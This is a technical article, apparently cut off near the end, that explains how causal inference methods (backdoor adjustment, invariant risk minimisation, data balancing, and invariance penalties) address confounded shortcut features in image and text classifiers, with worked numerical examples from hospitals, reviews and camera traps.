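# Backdoor adjustment, invariant training and feature recombination against confounded shortcuts in neural networks

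## Background: confounded shortcuts and three ways to remove them

A neural network that learns to classify images, scans or text from labelled examples can rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where people will use the model. Many shortcuts arise from a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the label and the feature, so that the two are correlated although neither causes the other. The confounder might be the hospital that made a scan or the region where a photographer worked. Machine learning researchers have drawn on causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations, for three families of methods against shortcuts. The first averages over the confounder, the second trains a single predictor to be optimal in several data sources, and the third mixes the features of different examples.

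### Why ordinary training uses the background

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment about a network trained to tell cows from camels. In the training pictures, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in the desert. The network reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

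*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for cows on a beach included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". The paper's measurements come from camera traps, which stay in one spot and fire when an animal passes, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. A classifier trained on ten locations in the American Southwest mislabelled 19.06% of animal pictures from those locations and 41.04% from nine new ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the only cause. Lighting and camera type also change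 with the location.

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It picks the network parameters θ that make the average loss on the pooled training data as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

This average does not depend on which part of the picture the network used. A rule based only on the ground classifies most of the cows and camels correctly. Even a network that recognises the animal can lower its loss further by also using the ground when the animal is small, blurred or half hidden, so the predictor with the lowest loss tends to use both. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that networks tend to pick up whichever feature is easier to learn, and rely more on the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the shortcut. Very large networks can also memorise the few cows on sand instead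 of learning what a cow looks like.

The usual test does not expose shortcuts, because the test set is a random portion of the same data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position score equally well until the layout changes, so distinguishing them requires measuring *out-of-distribution accuracy*, the accuracy on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data of the same kind would not solve the problem either, because cows, for example, mostly do stand on grass, and new pictures would show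 the same association.

Large pretrained models also learn confounded shortcuts. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used model pretrained on captioned images, to tell waterbirds from landbirds on the Waterbirds benchmark, where the birds appear against land or water. When 95% of the training birds were on the matching background, CLIP's average accuracy was 88.8%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value it handles worst, was 72.6%. When every training bird matched its background, worst-group accuracy dropped to 23.8%. Chance is 50%, so the model was mostly classifying that group by the background rather than the bird.

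Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task were to identify the habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the shortcut.

### Representations, confounders and causal graphs

A network's *representation*, written Φ(x), is the vector of numbers that it computes from an input x and passes to its final layer. The *final layer*, w, is usually linear and turns this vector into a prediction, so the whole predictor is w applied to Φ(x). A shortcut can affect a prediction only if Φ encodes it and w puts weight on it.

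A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the cows and camels, a simple graph has three variables: the region where the photographer worked (Z), the ground in the picture (X) and the animal (Y). Region has arrows to both ground and animal, because an alpine valley has both grass and cows. There is no arrow between ground and animal. Region is the confounder, and it makes the ground a shortcut.

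Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case from medicine. A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. The hospital is associated with both the token and the chance of disease, but the token does not cause pneumonia.

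Many machine learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself, such as the token or the grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends reserving the word for the common cause. The distinction matters in practice because averaging over the confounder requires knowing the hospital, not just the token. Some shortcuts have no confounder. A photographer's signature may appear only on the waterbird pictures because of how someone assembled the dataset. A feature caused by the label can also predict it well until something else changes that feature.

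### Seeing a value and setting it

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise and fall together because hot weather raises both. High sales are therefore a reason to expect more crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not prevent any. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use this example in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, to distinguish two probabilities. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone fixed X at x in every case. Fixing X deletes every arrow into X in the causal graph and leaves the rest unchanged. In the cow example, seeing grass makes a cow likely, but putting grass under a camel does not change which animal it is.

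Randomised experiments measure the second probability directly. Without one, it is sometimes possible to compute it from ordinary data. Suppose Z influences both X and Y, and X may influence Y as well. After the surgery X no longer depends on Z, so the values of Z have their overall frequencies P(z) at every setting of X. The surgery also leaves untouched the way Y responds to X and Z, so P(Y | X, z) stays as it was. Together these give the *adjustment formula*:

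P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability has nearly the same form:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

Only the weights differ. Seeing X is evidence about Z, and P(z | X) lets that evidence in, whereas P(z) keeps it out.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work the formula through for a drug, with sex as Z and 700 patients, of whom 350 took it.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Share of takers | Share of non-takers | Share of all patients |
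|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 93% | 87% | 25% | 77% | 51% |
| Women | 73% | 69% | 75% | 23% | 49% |

The drug helps both men and women. Yet overall, about 78% of takers recovered, compared with 83% of non-takers, because most takers were women, who recovered less often than men with or without the drug. Weighting both columns of recovery rates by the shares in the last column gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without, a benefit of five percentage points.

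*An Introduction to Causal Modelling* (Baishya and Srinivasan, 2025) gives an example closer to a pure shortcut. In a small heart-transplant trial, 7 of 13 treated patients died, compared with 3 of 7 untreated patients, so transplants appear harmful. But critically ill patients were more likely to get a transplant. Two thirds of the critically ill patients and one quarter of the stable patients died, whether or not they got one. Adjusting for severity of illness therefore removes the association entirely, as adjusting for region would remove the link between grass and cow.

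### Which variables to adjust for

The formula is correct only for a suitable Z. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave the test that most later work uses. A path between X and Y is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A *backdoor path* is one that begins with an arrow into X, such as ground ← region → animal. It carries correlation between X and Y without carrying any effect of X. A set of variables Z satisfies the *backdoor criterion* if

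1. no member of Z is a descendant of X, meaning something that X influences directly or through other variables, and
2. Z blocks every backdoor path between X and Y.

Conditioning on a variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a *collider*, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path until someone conditions on it or one of its descendants. For example, if a hospital admits people who have either of two unrelated illnesses, its patients without the first illness are more likely than its other patients to have the second. Adjusting for everything in the dataset can therefore create a false correlation as well as remove one.

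The first condition also rules out adjusting for something the treatment affects. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure hides part of the drug's effect. Z need not contain the confounder itself. When income affects both who takes a drug and how much people weigh, and weight affects recovery, the backdoor path is drug ← income → weight → recovery. Adjusting for weight is enough to block this path if the graph is right.

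Backdoor adjustment depends on knowing the causal graph, which the data alone cannot supply. The data must also contain every value of X within every value of Z, or P(Y | X, z) cannot be estimated for the missing combinations. For example, if one hospital put its token on all its scans, nobody can estimate from those scans how its patients would be classified without the token.

Backdoor adjustment is unrelated to backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model by tampering with its training data.

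### Mechanisms that stay the same

The derivation above assumed that changing one mechanism in a system leaves the others unchanged. Applied to data from several places, this implies that the mechanism that produces the label should be the same wherever the data came from, while the strength of a shortcut varies. An *environment* is a part of the data collected under its own conditions, such as one hospital, country or year. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. This variation is the clue that pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow, and the usual practice of pooling and shuffling the data removes it. In their numerical example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the noise in X₁ and Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone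 has a weight of 1 in both environments. When both variables are used, the best weight on X₂ is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM would put most of its weight on X₂, which predicts Y better in these data, but the model's error can grow without limit once something other than Y changes X₂.

### The three families

*Backdoor adjustment* applies the formula to a classifier by averaging its predictions over the confounder's overall distribution, so inferring which hospital or region an input came from does not improve its predictions. The basic version requires recorded confounder values for the training examples.

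*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) aims to learn a representation for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. It requires environment labels and a shortcut whose strength differs between environments.

*Feature recombination* builds training examples by combining the supposed causal features of one example with the supposed shortcut features of another, such as a cow's shape with a desert background, so that the shortcut stops predicting the label. It requires a representation that separates the two kinds of features.

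There is some evidence that representations split in this way when the shortcut is a background. Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 scenes by pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds, then compared each scene's representation with the sum of the representations of its two parts. The average similarity, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. Comparable networks trained only on labelled images scored 0.72 to 0.75. But the experimenters already had the two parts separately, and recovering them from a finished photograph is harder. Their method also depends on separating object from background, so it does not apply where the shortcut belongs to the object itself, as with attributes of a face.

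## Drawing the causal graph before choosing a method

Several causal graphs can produce the same table of label and shortcut counts, so a correlation between the two is not enough to determine the remedy. Below, Y is the label, A is the shortcut, Z is a confounder, and W is the set of input features the classifier should use.

### Three origins of the same correlation

In the graph A ← Z → Y, a common cause Z affects both the shortcut A and the label Y. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting from a product review whether other customers voted it helpful. Books may get more positive reviews than clothing, and people who buy books may be more likely to vote a review helpful. Product type then makes a positive tone correlate with helpfulness votes, even though the tone doesn't cause them.

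Selection bias comes from how examples enter the dataset. Suppose a dataset of film reviews includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror is correlated with high scores in the dataset, even if genre and score are unrelated among all films. The graph is A → S ← Y, where A is genre, Y is score and S is inclusion in the dataset. S is a collider, and anyone who uses the dataset has already conditioned on it.

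The label can also produce the cue directly (Y → A). MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its annotators received the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it. Sentences written as contradictions contain negations such as "not" far more often than the others, so a classifier can do well by looking for them.

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) derived the conditions a classifier must meet for each origin. They assume that W causes Y, as when a review's content affects the votes it receives. The rules for blocked paths then give the conditions below.

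- With a common cause, the path is W → Y ← Z → A. The label is a collider and blocks it, so W and A are independent overall. Among examples with the same label they are dependent.
- When the label produces the cue, the path is W → Y → A. W and A are correlated overall and independent within each label.
- Under selection, the path is W → Y → S ← A, and conditioning on S has opened it. Holding the label fixed closes it again, so W and A are independent within each label.

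A representation that contains only W must show the same pattern as W. It should therefore be independent of the shortcut overall in the common-cause case, and independent of it within each label in the other two cases. Kaur and colleagues proved that no single constraint of this kind is correct for every graph. On a two-class digit task in which the link between colour and label changed at test time, ERM reached 30.9% accuracy, below the 50% expected by chance. Three methods with a fixed constraint across environments scored between 29.4% and 50.0%, while the constraint derived from the graph gave 70.4%. Invariant risk minimisation may depend less on which case applies when the environments differ enough. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found that it beat ERM on text in all three cases.

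### Causal and anti-causal tasks

The direction of the arrow between the input and the label also matters. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal tasks, which predict an effect from its cause, from *anti-causal tasks*, in which the label causes the input. Reading handwritten digits is anti-causal because the intention to write a 7 produces the image. Diagnosing a disease from a scan is also anti-causal. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), classifiers seem to solve anti-causal problems more often than causal ones. The same text can be the input to either kind of task. Predicting a review's helpfulness votes is causal because the votes depend on the text, while predicting its star rating is anti-causal because the rating comes first and the text explains it.

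If X causes Y, there is no reason to expect P(Y | X) to change when the mix of inputs changes. If Y causes X, as when a disease produces the signs seen on a scan, P(X | Y) is the stable part, and P(Y | X) changes whenever the disease becomes more or less common.

The direction of the arrow between image and label can depend on how people made the labels. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2024) consider images that annotators labelled by looking at them, so the image causes the label. For the cow pictures, the full chain is animal → image → recorded label. Painting a camel over the cow in the picture would change what the annotator writes down but not which animal stood in the field. A diagnosis that a radiologist read off a scan is likewise an effect of the scan, while one from a later laboratory test is not.

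### What backdoor adjustment computes in an anti-causal task

Papers that apply backdoor adjustment to images often describe the result as the causal effect of the image on the label. In an anti-causal task, where the label causes the image, that effect is zero, just as editing a scan does not make the patient ill. Setting X deletes the arrows into X, and Y is upstream of them, so P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y) for every image x. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) states the general result, with chest X-rays from different hospitals as its example. A classifier that output P(Y | do(X)) would give every patient the same score.

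The adjustment formula does not give this constant because its conditions fail. The arrow X ← Y is itself a backdoor path, and no Z can block it because it has no intermediate variable. The sum Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z) still has a meaning, which an invented example can illustrate. Two hospitals contribute equal numbers of scans, and 10% of patients have the disease at hospital A and 50% at hospital B. At both hospitals, a sign on the scan appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Each hospital's token occasionally appears on the other's scans, so every combination exists.

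For a patient with the sign, Bayes' rule gives a 47% chance of disease at hospital A and 89% at hospital B. A network that reads the token will output a probability close to one of these. The adjusted score is their average, 68%, whichever token is on the scan. P(Y | do(X)) would be 30%, the overall rate of disease. If both hospitals had a rate of 30%, the correct probability for this patient would be 77%.

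The adjusted score averages the predictions that would be right in each hospital, weighted by how common the hospitals are rather than by how much the scan resembles theirs. It is useful because the token no longer changes it, but it is not a causal effect and may not be the correct probability at any particular hospital.

### Which independence to enforce

A more direct aim is that changing the shortcut should not change the prediction. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′, where X(a) is what the input would have been if the shortcut A (Z in their notation) had taken the value a and everything else had stayed the same. For example, a review should get the same predicted helpfulness whether its author was cheerful or grumpy. The same requirement makes sense for reward models that score a language model's answers.

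Nobody observes both versions of a review, so we cannot check invariance directly in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues proved that invariance has consequences we can check, and that these depend on the causal graph. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Task | Source of the correlation between A and Y | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Common cause, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ A within each label |
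| Causal | Common cause, no selection | f(X) ⊥ A overall |
| Causal | Selection, no common cause | f(X) ⊥ A within each label |

The last row also requires the assumption that the rest of the input carries no information about the label once W and A are known. Fairness researchers call the overall condition demographic parity and the within-label condition equalised odds.

Veitch and colleagues enforce a condition by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for examples with and without the shortcut, either overall or separately for each label. The method needs only one environment, but it requires a record of the shortcut or a proxy for it, such as the star rating for tone.

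Choosing the wrong row harms the classifier. Suppose an anti-causal task has balanced classes, and the shortcut appears in 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. A perfect classifier predicts "positive" for 80% of the examples with the shortcut and 20% of those without it, so requiring equal rates of positive predictions in the two groups rules it out. The network can meet the requirement by ignoring part of W, which reduces accuracy, or by detecting the shortcut and adjusting its predictions to offset it, which leaves them dependent on the shortcut. The opposite mistake is to use a within-label penalty on a causal task with a common cause. This penalises W itself, because W and A are dependent within each label.

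The experiments mostly support this. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict review scores, an anti-causal task. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and" so that the suffix correlated with the score, then swapped the suffixes at test time. With the within-label penalty, the swap changed 1.4% of predicted labels, with little loss of accuracy. With the overall penalty, it changed at best 2.8%, and making the penalty strong enough to produce stable probabilities left accuracy very low. On unmodified reviews, where the task was to recognise clothing products and the shortcut was sentiment, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives. On MNLI, the within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the overall penalty did no better than ordinary training.

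Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance, because independence is necessary but not sufficient. A predictor can have matching distributions and still change its answer on individual examples. Invariance also discards useful information when the shortcut affects something that helps prediction. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more helpful review, but a fully invariant predictor must ignore the extra length. If W and A share a cause of their own, the penalties discard more information than necessary.

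### When balancing the data works

An analyst can also balance the data by dropping examples, or by weighting each one by P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A), so that the label Y and the shortcut A become independent. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that whether this helps also depends on the causal graph.

Balancing the training data works in a simple anti-causal task. Networks learned to tell low digits from high ones in images with a strip of red or blue noise whose colour usually matched the label. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, ordinary training gave 71.7% accuracy overall and 38.0% in the worst group, while training on balanced data gave 88.0% and 83.6%. Within each label, the digit's shape is independent of the colour, so dropping images by colour doesn't change the distribution of shapes in each class.

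In a causal task with a common cause, W → Y ← Z → A, balancing changes the distribution of W within each value of A. In an invented set of 1,200 reviews, W is whether the review is detailed or brief, Y is whether readers vote for it, Z is the product category and A is the tone. Half the reviews are of books and all of those are cheerful. The other half are of clothing and all of those are grumpy. Half the reviews in each category are detailed. Readers vote for every detailed book review, half of the brief book reviews, half of the detailed clothing reviews and none of the brief clothing reviews. Balancing keeps 150 randomly drawn reviews from each combination of tone and vote.

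| Tone | Vote | Reviews | Detailed | Kept | Detailed among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Helpful | 450 | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Cheerful | Not helpful | 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Grumpy | Helpful | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Grumpy | Not helpful | 450 | 150 | 150 | 50 |

1. Before balancing, half of the cheerful reviews and half of the grumpy ones are detailed. Detail and tone are independent, as the graph implies.
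2. Within each vote they are not. A grumpy review that won votes must have been detailed, while a cheerful one may have won them for being about a book.
3. Balancing changes how many reviews of each tone have each vote, and so changes the mixture of these unequal groups. Afterwards 100 of 300 cheerful reviews are detailed, against 200 of 300 grumpy ones.
4. Tone no longer predicts votes on its own, but it still does among reviews of equal detail. Of the detailed reviews that remain, all the cheerful ones are helpful and only three quarters of the grumpy ones. A network still gains by reading the tone.
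5. Now add the penalty that is right for this graph, f(X) ⊥ A overall. On the original data, a classifier that used only detail would satisfy it at no cost. On the balanced data the same classifier violates it, so the penalty pushes the network away from the feature it should use.

Schrouff and colleagues derived this for the general case and saw the effect in an experiment on review helpfulness with artificial suffixes. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty kept accuracy nearly constant as the correlation between suffix and label varied at test time. On balanced data, accuracy varied more under medium penalties than it did on the original data, and was lower overall at similar penalty strengths. Balancing without a penalty helped somewhat. Where suffix and label were unrelated, it gave 58.3% accuracy and 39.9% in the worst group, compared with 55.8% and 9.2% after equalising only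 the class sizes. For this graph, they recommend the penalty without balancing.

Balancing can also fail in anti-causal tasks. Schrouff and colleagues added a second shortcut to the digits, a green cross whose position correlated with the label, and balanced only on colour. Worst-group accuracy was 55.5% once the cross became uninformative. Adding the within-label penalty for colour reduced accuracy to chance, probably because the network then relied on the cross alone.

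A different failure arises when one feature depends on both the label and the shortcut. Suppose a mark appears whenever Y = 1 or A = 1, and the two are independent coin flips. The probability that Y = 1 is 2/3 with the mark and 0 without it, so the best prediction from the mark averages 2/3 when A = 1 and 1/3 when A = 0, even though label and shortcut are balanced. In the digit version, a network trained on balanced data was 90.3% accurate on similar data, but its worst-group accuracy fell to zero once the colour no longer depended on the label. The within-label penalty helped substantially in this case.

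Equalising the classes alone can make the shortcut less evenly distributed across the dataset. If a quarter of the examples are positive, and all of those and a third of the negatives carry the shortcut, then half of all examples carry it before the classes are equalised and two thirds carry it afterwards.

### Variables to leave out of the adjustment

*Prespecification of Structure for Optimizing Data Collection and Research Transparency* (2022) warns against adjusting for every recorded variable as a precaution, because some may be colliders. Even a variable that comes before the features of interest can be a collider. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains one such case, M-bias, in which two unobserved causes both affect a background variable that looks harmless.

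Suppose portable scanners leave a mark on the image and often produce blurry pictures. Doctors order a second scan when the first is blurry or when the patient seems very ill. The graph is mark ← scanner → second scan ← severity → diagnosis. Across all patients, the mark and the diagnosis are unrelated. Among patients who had a second scan, those without the mark mostly had a clear first picture, so their doctors more likely ordered it because they seemed very ill. Adjusting for the second scan therefore makes a missing mark a sign of disease. Simulation studies cited in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) suggest that this bias, called M-bias, is often not serious unless the dependencies are strong and non-linear.

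Adjusting for an intermediate variable hides part of an effect, as in the blood-pressure example, and can also create a false correlation. Suppose good writing gets a review featured on the front page, and featured reviews collect votes. If reviews of popular products also get featured more and attract more votes, being featured is also a collider. Among featured reviews, the badly written ones tend to be about popular products, which makes bad writing look better than it is. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) describes this kind of bias in studies that try to separate direct from indirect effects.

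In an anti-causal task, the variables to avoid adjusting for are those that the label affects. If every patient with pneumonia gets antibiotics and nobody else does, then P(Y | X, antibiotics) is 1 and P(Y | X, no antibiotics) is 0 for any scan. The adjusted score is then the share of patients on antibiotics, regardless of what the scan shows.

A predictive model may still condition on a collider to gain accuracy (*Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data*, 2018). The gain lasts only while the pattern that produces it holds.

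### Questions to answer before training

Drawing the causal graph mostly requires knowing how people made the labels and how examples got into the dataset. Kaur and colleagues note that the full graph is unnecessary, because the type of link between label and shortcut determines which constraint to use. The data can help identify this link if someone recorded the shortcuts and the environment, and if all the shortcuts correlated with the label have the same origin. If the label is independent of the environment once the shortcut is fixed, the correlation comes from selection. If not, but the input is independent of the environment once both shortcut and label are fixed, the label causes the shortcut. Otherwise, the label and shortcut have a common cause. The test fails when the environments also differ in W, for example because one hospital sees more women. In that case, only knowledge of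 how the data arose can identify the link, and the constraints should hold within each environment rather than across the pooled data.

Basic backdoor adjustment is possible only if the confounder is recorded. Balancing and the penalties of Veitch and colleagues instead require labels for the shortcut, which is often easier to label afterwards. Invariant risk minimisation can work without either if environment labels are available, so it is worth saving them before pooling and shuffling the files.

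The choice of method depends on which correlations may change in use. If the classifier will run only in the hospitals that supplied the data, and their tokens and case mix will stay the same, removing the shortcut may reduce accuracy without any benefit. If the link between shortcut and label may weaken or reverse, the methods above apply. A change in how common each label is requires a separate correction, because the guarantees of Veitch and colleagues assume that class proportions stay the same. In the two-hospital example, the same sign on a scan means a 47% chance of disease at one hospital and 89% at the other, even for a classifier that ignores the token. For anti-causal tasks, Schölkopf and colleagues correct for this by keeping P(X | Y), inserting the new class proportions and reapplying Bayes' rule.

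## Adjusting for a confounder that was recorded

When the training data include the hospital, region or author behind each example, an analyst can apply the adjustment formula to almost any classifier. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, showed how to do this for text. Their method needs the confounder only during training, which suits the common case where it isn't recorded for new inputs.

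### Training with the confounder and summing it out

1. Add the confounder Z to each training example as an extra input and fit a model of P(y | x, z). Landeiro and Culotta used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
2. Estimate P(z) as the share of training examples with each value of Z.
3. For a new input x, compute P(y | x, z) once for every possible value of Z and average the results, weighting each by P(z).

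The last step is the adjustment formula, but Landeiro and Culotta make no causal claim for the result. They point out that it would be strange to say using a word causes a person to belong to a class. In a longer paper, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018), they write that "our goal is robust classification, not causal inference". By robust they mean that accuracy holds up under *confounding shift*, a change in P(Y | Z) between training and use.

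### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose hospitals 0 and 1 contribute equal numbers of clinical notes. The disease rate is 20% at hospital 0 and 80% at hospital 1. At both hospitals, a symptom word appears in 70% of notes about sick patients and 30% of notes about healthy ones. A style word, such as a local abbreviation, appears in 90% of notes from hospital 1 and 10% of notes from hospital 0, whatever the patient's health.

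Notes that contain both words and come from sick patients at hospital 1 make up 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252 of all notes. The same calculation gives 0.007 for sick patients at hospital 0, 0.027 for healthy patients at hospital 1, and 0.012 for healthy patients at hospital 0. The unadjusted probability of disease for a note with both words is therefore 0.259/0.298, or 0.87. For a note with the symptom word alone, it is 0.45.

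Once the hospital is known, the style word gives no further information about disease. A patient whose note has the symptom word has a 0.90 chance of disease at hospital 1 and 0.37 at hospital 0. Averaging over the hospitals gives 0.64, with or without the style word.

| Words in the note | Unadjusted | Hospital summed out | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom and style | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
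| Symptom only | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Style only | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unadjusted classifier uses only the style word and is right 74% of the time on data like the training data. Its accuracy would fall to 50% if both hospitals later had a disease rate of 50%, and to 26% if they swapped rates. The adjusted classifier, which uses the symptom word, would be right 70% of the time in all three cases, so it is four points less accurate than the unadjusted one if the rates don't change.

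### Why reweighting gives a different probability

The last column of the table comes from training with each note weighted by P(y)P(z)/P(y, z). Sick patients at hospital 1 and healthy patients at hospital 0 each make up 40% of the notes, so their weight is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The other two combinations each make up 10% and have a weight of 2.5. In the weighted data, half the patients at each hospital are sick, so the style word does not predict disease. The probability of disease given the symptom word is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70, which is the correct value wherever hospital and disease are independent and half the patients are sick.

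Summing out gives 0.64 because it leaves the hospitals' unequal disease rates in place. The figures 0.90 and 0.37 each depend on one hospital's disease rate, and the formula weights them equally. But the symptom word is evidence about the hospital, since sick patients are more common at hospital 1. Hospital 1 accounts for 62% of the notes with the symptom word, and weighting 0.90 and 0.37 by 62% and 38% gives 0.70. The adjustment formula ignores all evidence about the hospital, including evidence that comes through the disease. Reweighting instead breaks the link between hospital and disease, so the symptom word is no longer evidence about the hospital.

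The two corrections rank these notes identically and give the same classifications at a cut-off of 0.5, but their probabilities differ. A clinic that orders a further test above 65% would therefore test patients with the symptom word under only one of them. Reweighting is the better choice here because the task is anti-causal. In a causal task with a common cause, it can make a classifier depend on the shortcut, as Schrouff and colleagues showed.

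### How two extra inputs affect thousands of weights

Landeiro and Culotta's classifiers have thousands of inputs, one for each word, and the method adds only two, one for each value of Z. The input that matches the example's value is set to a number v and the other to 0. Because training penalises large weights, a few inputs that predict the label very well can leave the others with less weight than their usefulness warrants. Landeiro and Culotta cite an early self-driving system trained on roads with a prominent ditch alongside. The system relied on the ditch and drove badly where there was none. They use the same effect on purpose. The two inputs for Z account for whatever Z can predict about the label, so words that merely reveal Z lose their weight.

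A simplified case shows why v matters. Suppose the style word appears in every note from hospital 1 and in none from hospital 0, so it carries the same information as the two added inputs. The penalty is smallest when the style word accounts for 1/(1 + 2v²) of the hospital's effect on the score, which is a third for v = 1 and 0.5% for v = 10. With k such words, their combined share is k/(k + 2v²), so 200 of them would account for half the effect even at v = 10.

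Averaging over Z does not change how this classifier ranks inputs. In a logistic regression without interactions, P(y | x, z) rises with the same weighted sum of words for every z, so the average does too. The robustness comes from training with Z, and averaging gives a probability when Z is unknown.

In one experiment, a classifier had to tell Twitter users in New York from those in Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. With v = 10, the weights on words such as "makeup" and "bestie" moved close to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of theirs. To choose v, Landeiro and Culotta suggest resampling the training data to simulate many shifts and computing the F1 score for each v across these shifts. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives found. They pick the v with the highest average F1 minus its standard deviation.

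### Results under simulated and natural shifts

The Twitter data covered 6,000 users. A second dataset had 50,000 film reviews. Its task was to predict whether a review was positive, and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Landeiro and Culotta created a shift by sampling the training and test sets separately. The share of men who lived in New York, for example, might be 30% in training and 90% in testing, while the overall shares of men and of New Yorkers stayed the same. Landeiro and Culotta varied this share from 10% to 90% in both sets without altering any labels.

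As the training and test sets diverged, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fell from 85% to 60% in one dataset. Landeiro and Culotta report that adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81% in one setting. On the Twitter data, adjustment with v = 10 was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression under large shifts and about two points less accurate than the best method when there was no shift. Discarding examples until every combination of city and gender was equally common worked about as well under large shifts. On the film reviews, discarding examples was about ten points worse than the other methods, because only 5% of positive reviews were of horror films and so little data was left. Across the two datasets, adjustment was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression at 19 levels of shift and significantly worse at 8, mostly where the two sets were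 similar.

The 2018 paper also tests a naturally occurring shift. The task was to predict the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, and the confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. Between the training period in late 2013 and test periods up to August 2016, the correlation between party and topic changed by as much as 0.4. Ordinary logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.785 when the correlation had not changed and 0.64 when it had changed most. Adjustment scored about the same when there was no change and about eight points higher when the change was largest.

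### Clinical notes pooled from two sources

Medical researchers often combine notes from several institutions to get enough training data. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on 4,405 passages annotated for drug abuse. Of the passages about chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, 41.1% mentioned drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of those about intensive care patients in MIMIC, a public hospital database. The gap probably reflects how annotators selected the notes rather than real differences between the patients.

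Each training set had 2,000 passages, with a positive rate of 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC. The ratio of the MIMIC rate to the Washington rate, called α, was therefore 0.4. In test sets of 500 passages, Ding and colleagues varied α from 0 to 10 but kept the overall positive rate and the mix of sources the same as in training. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how well a model ranks positive passages above negative ones and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

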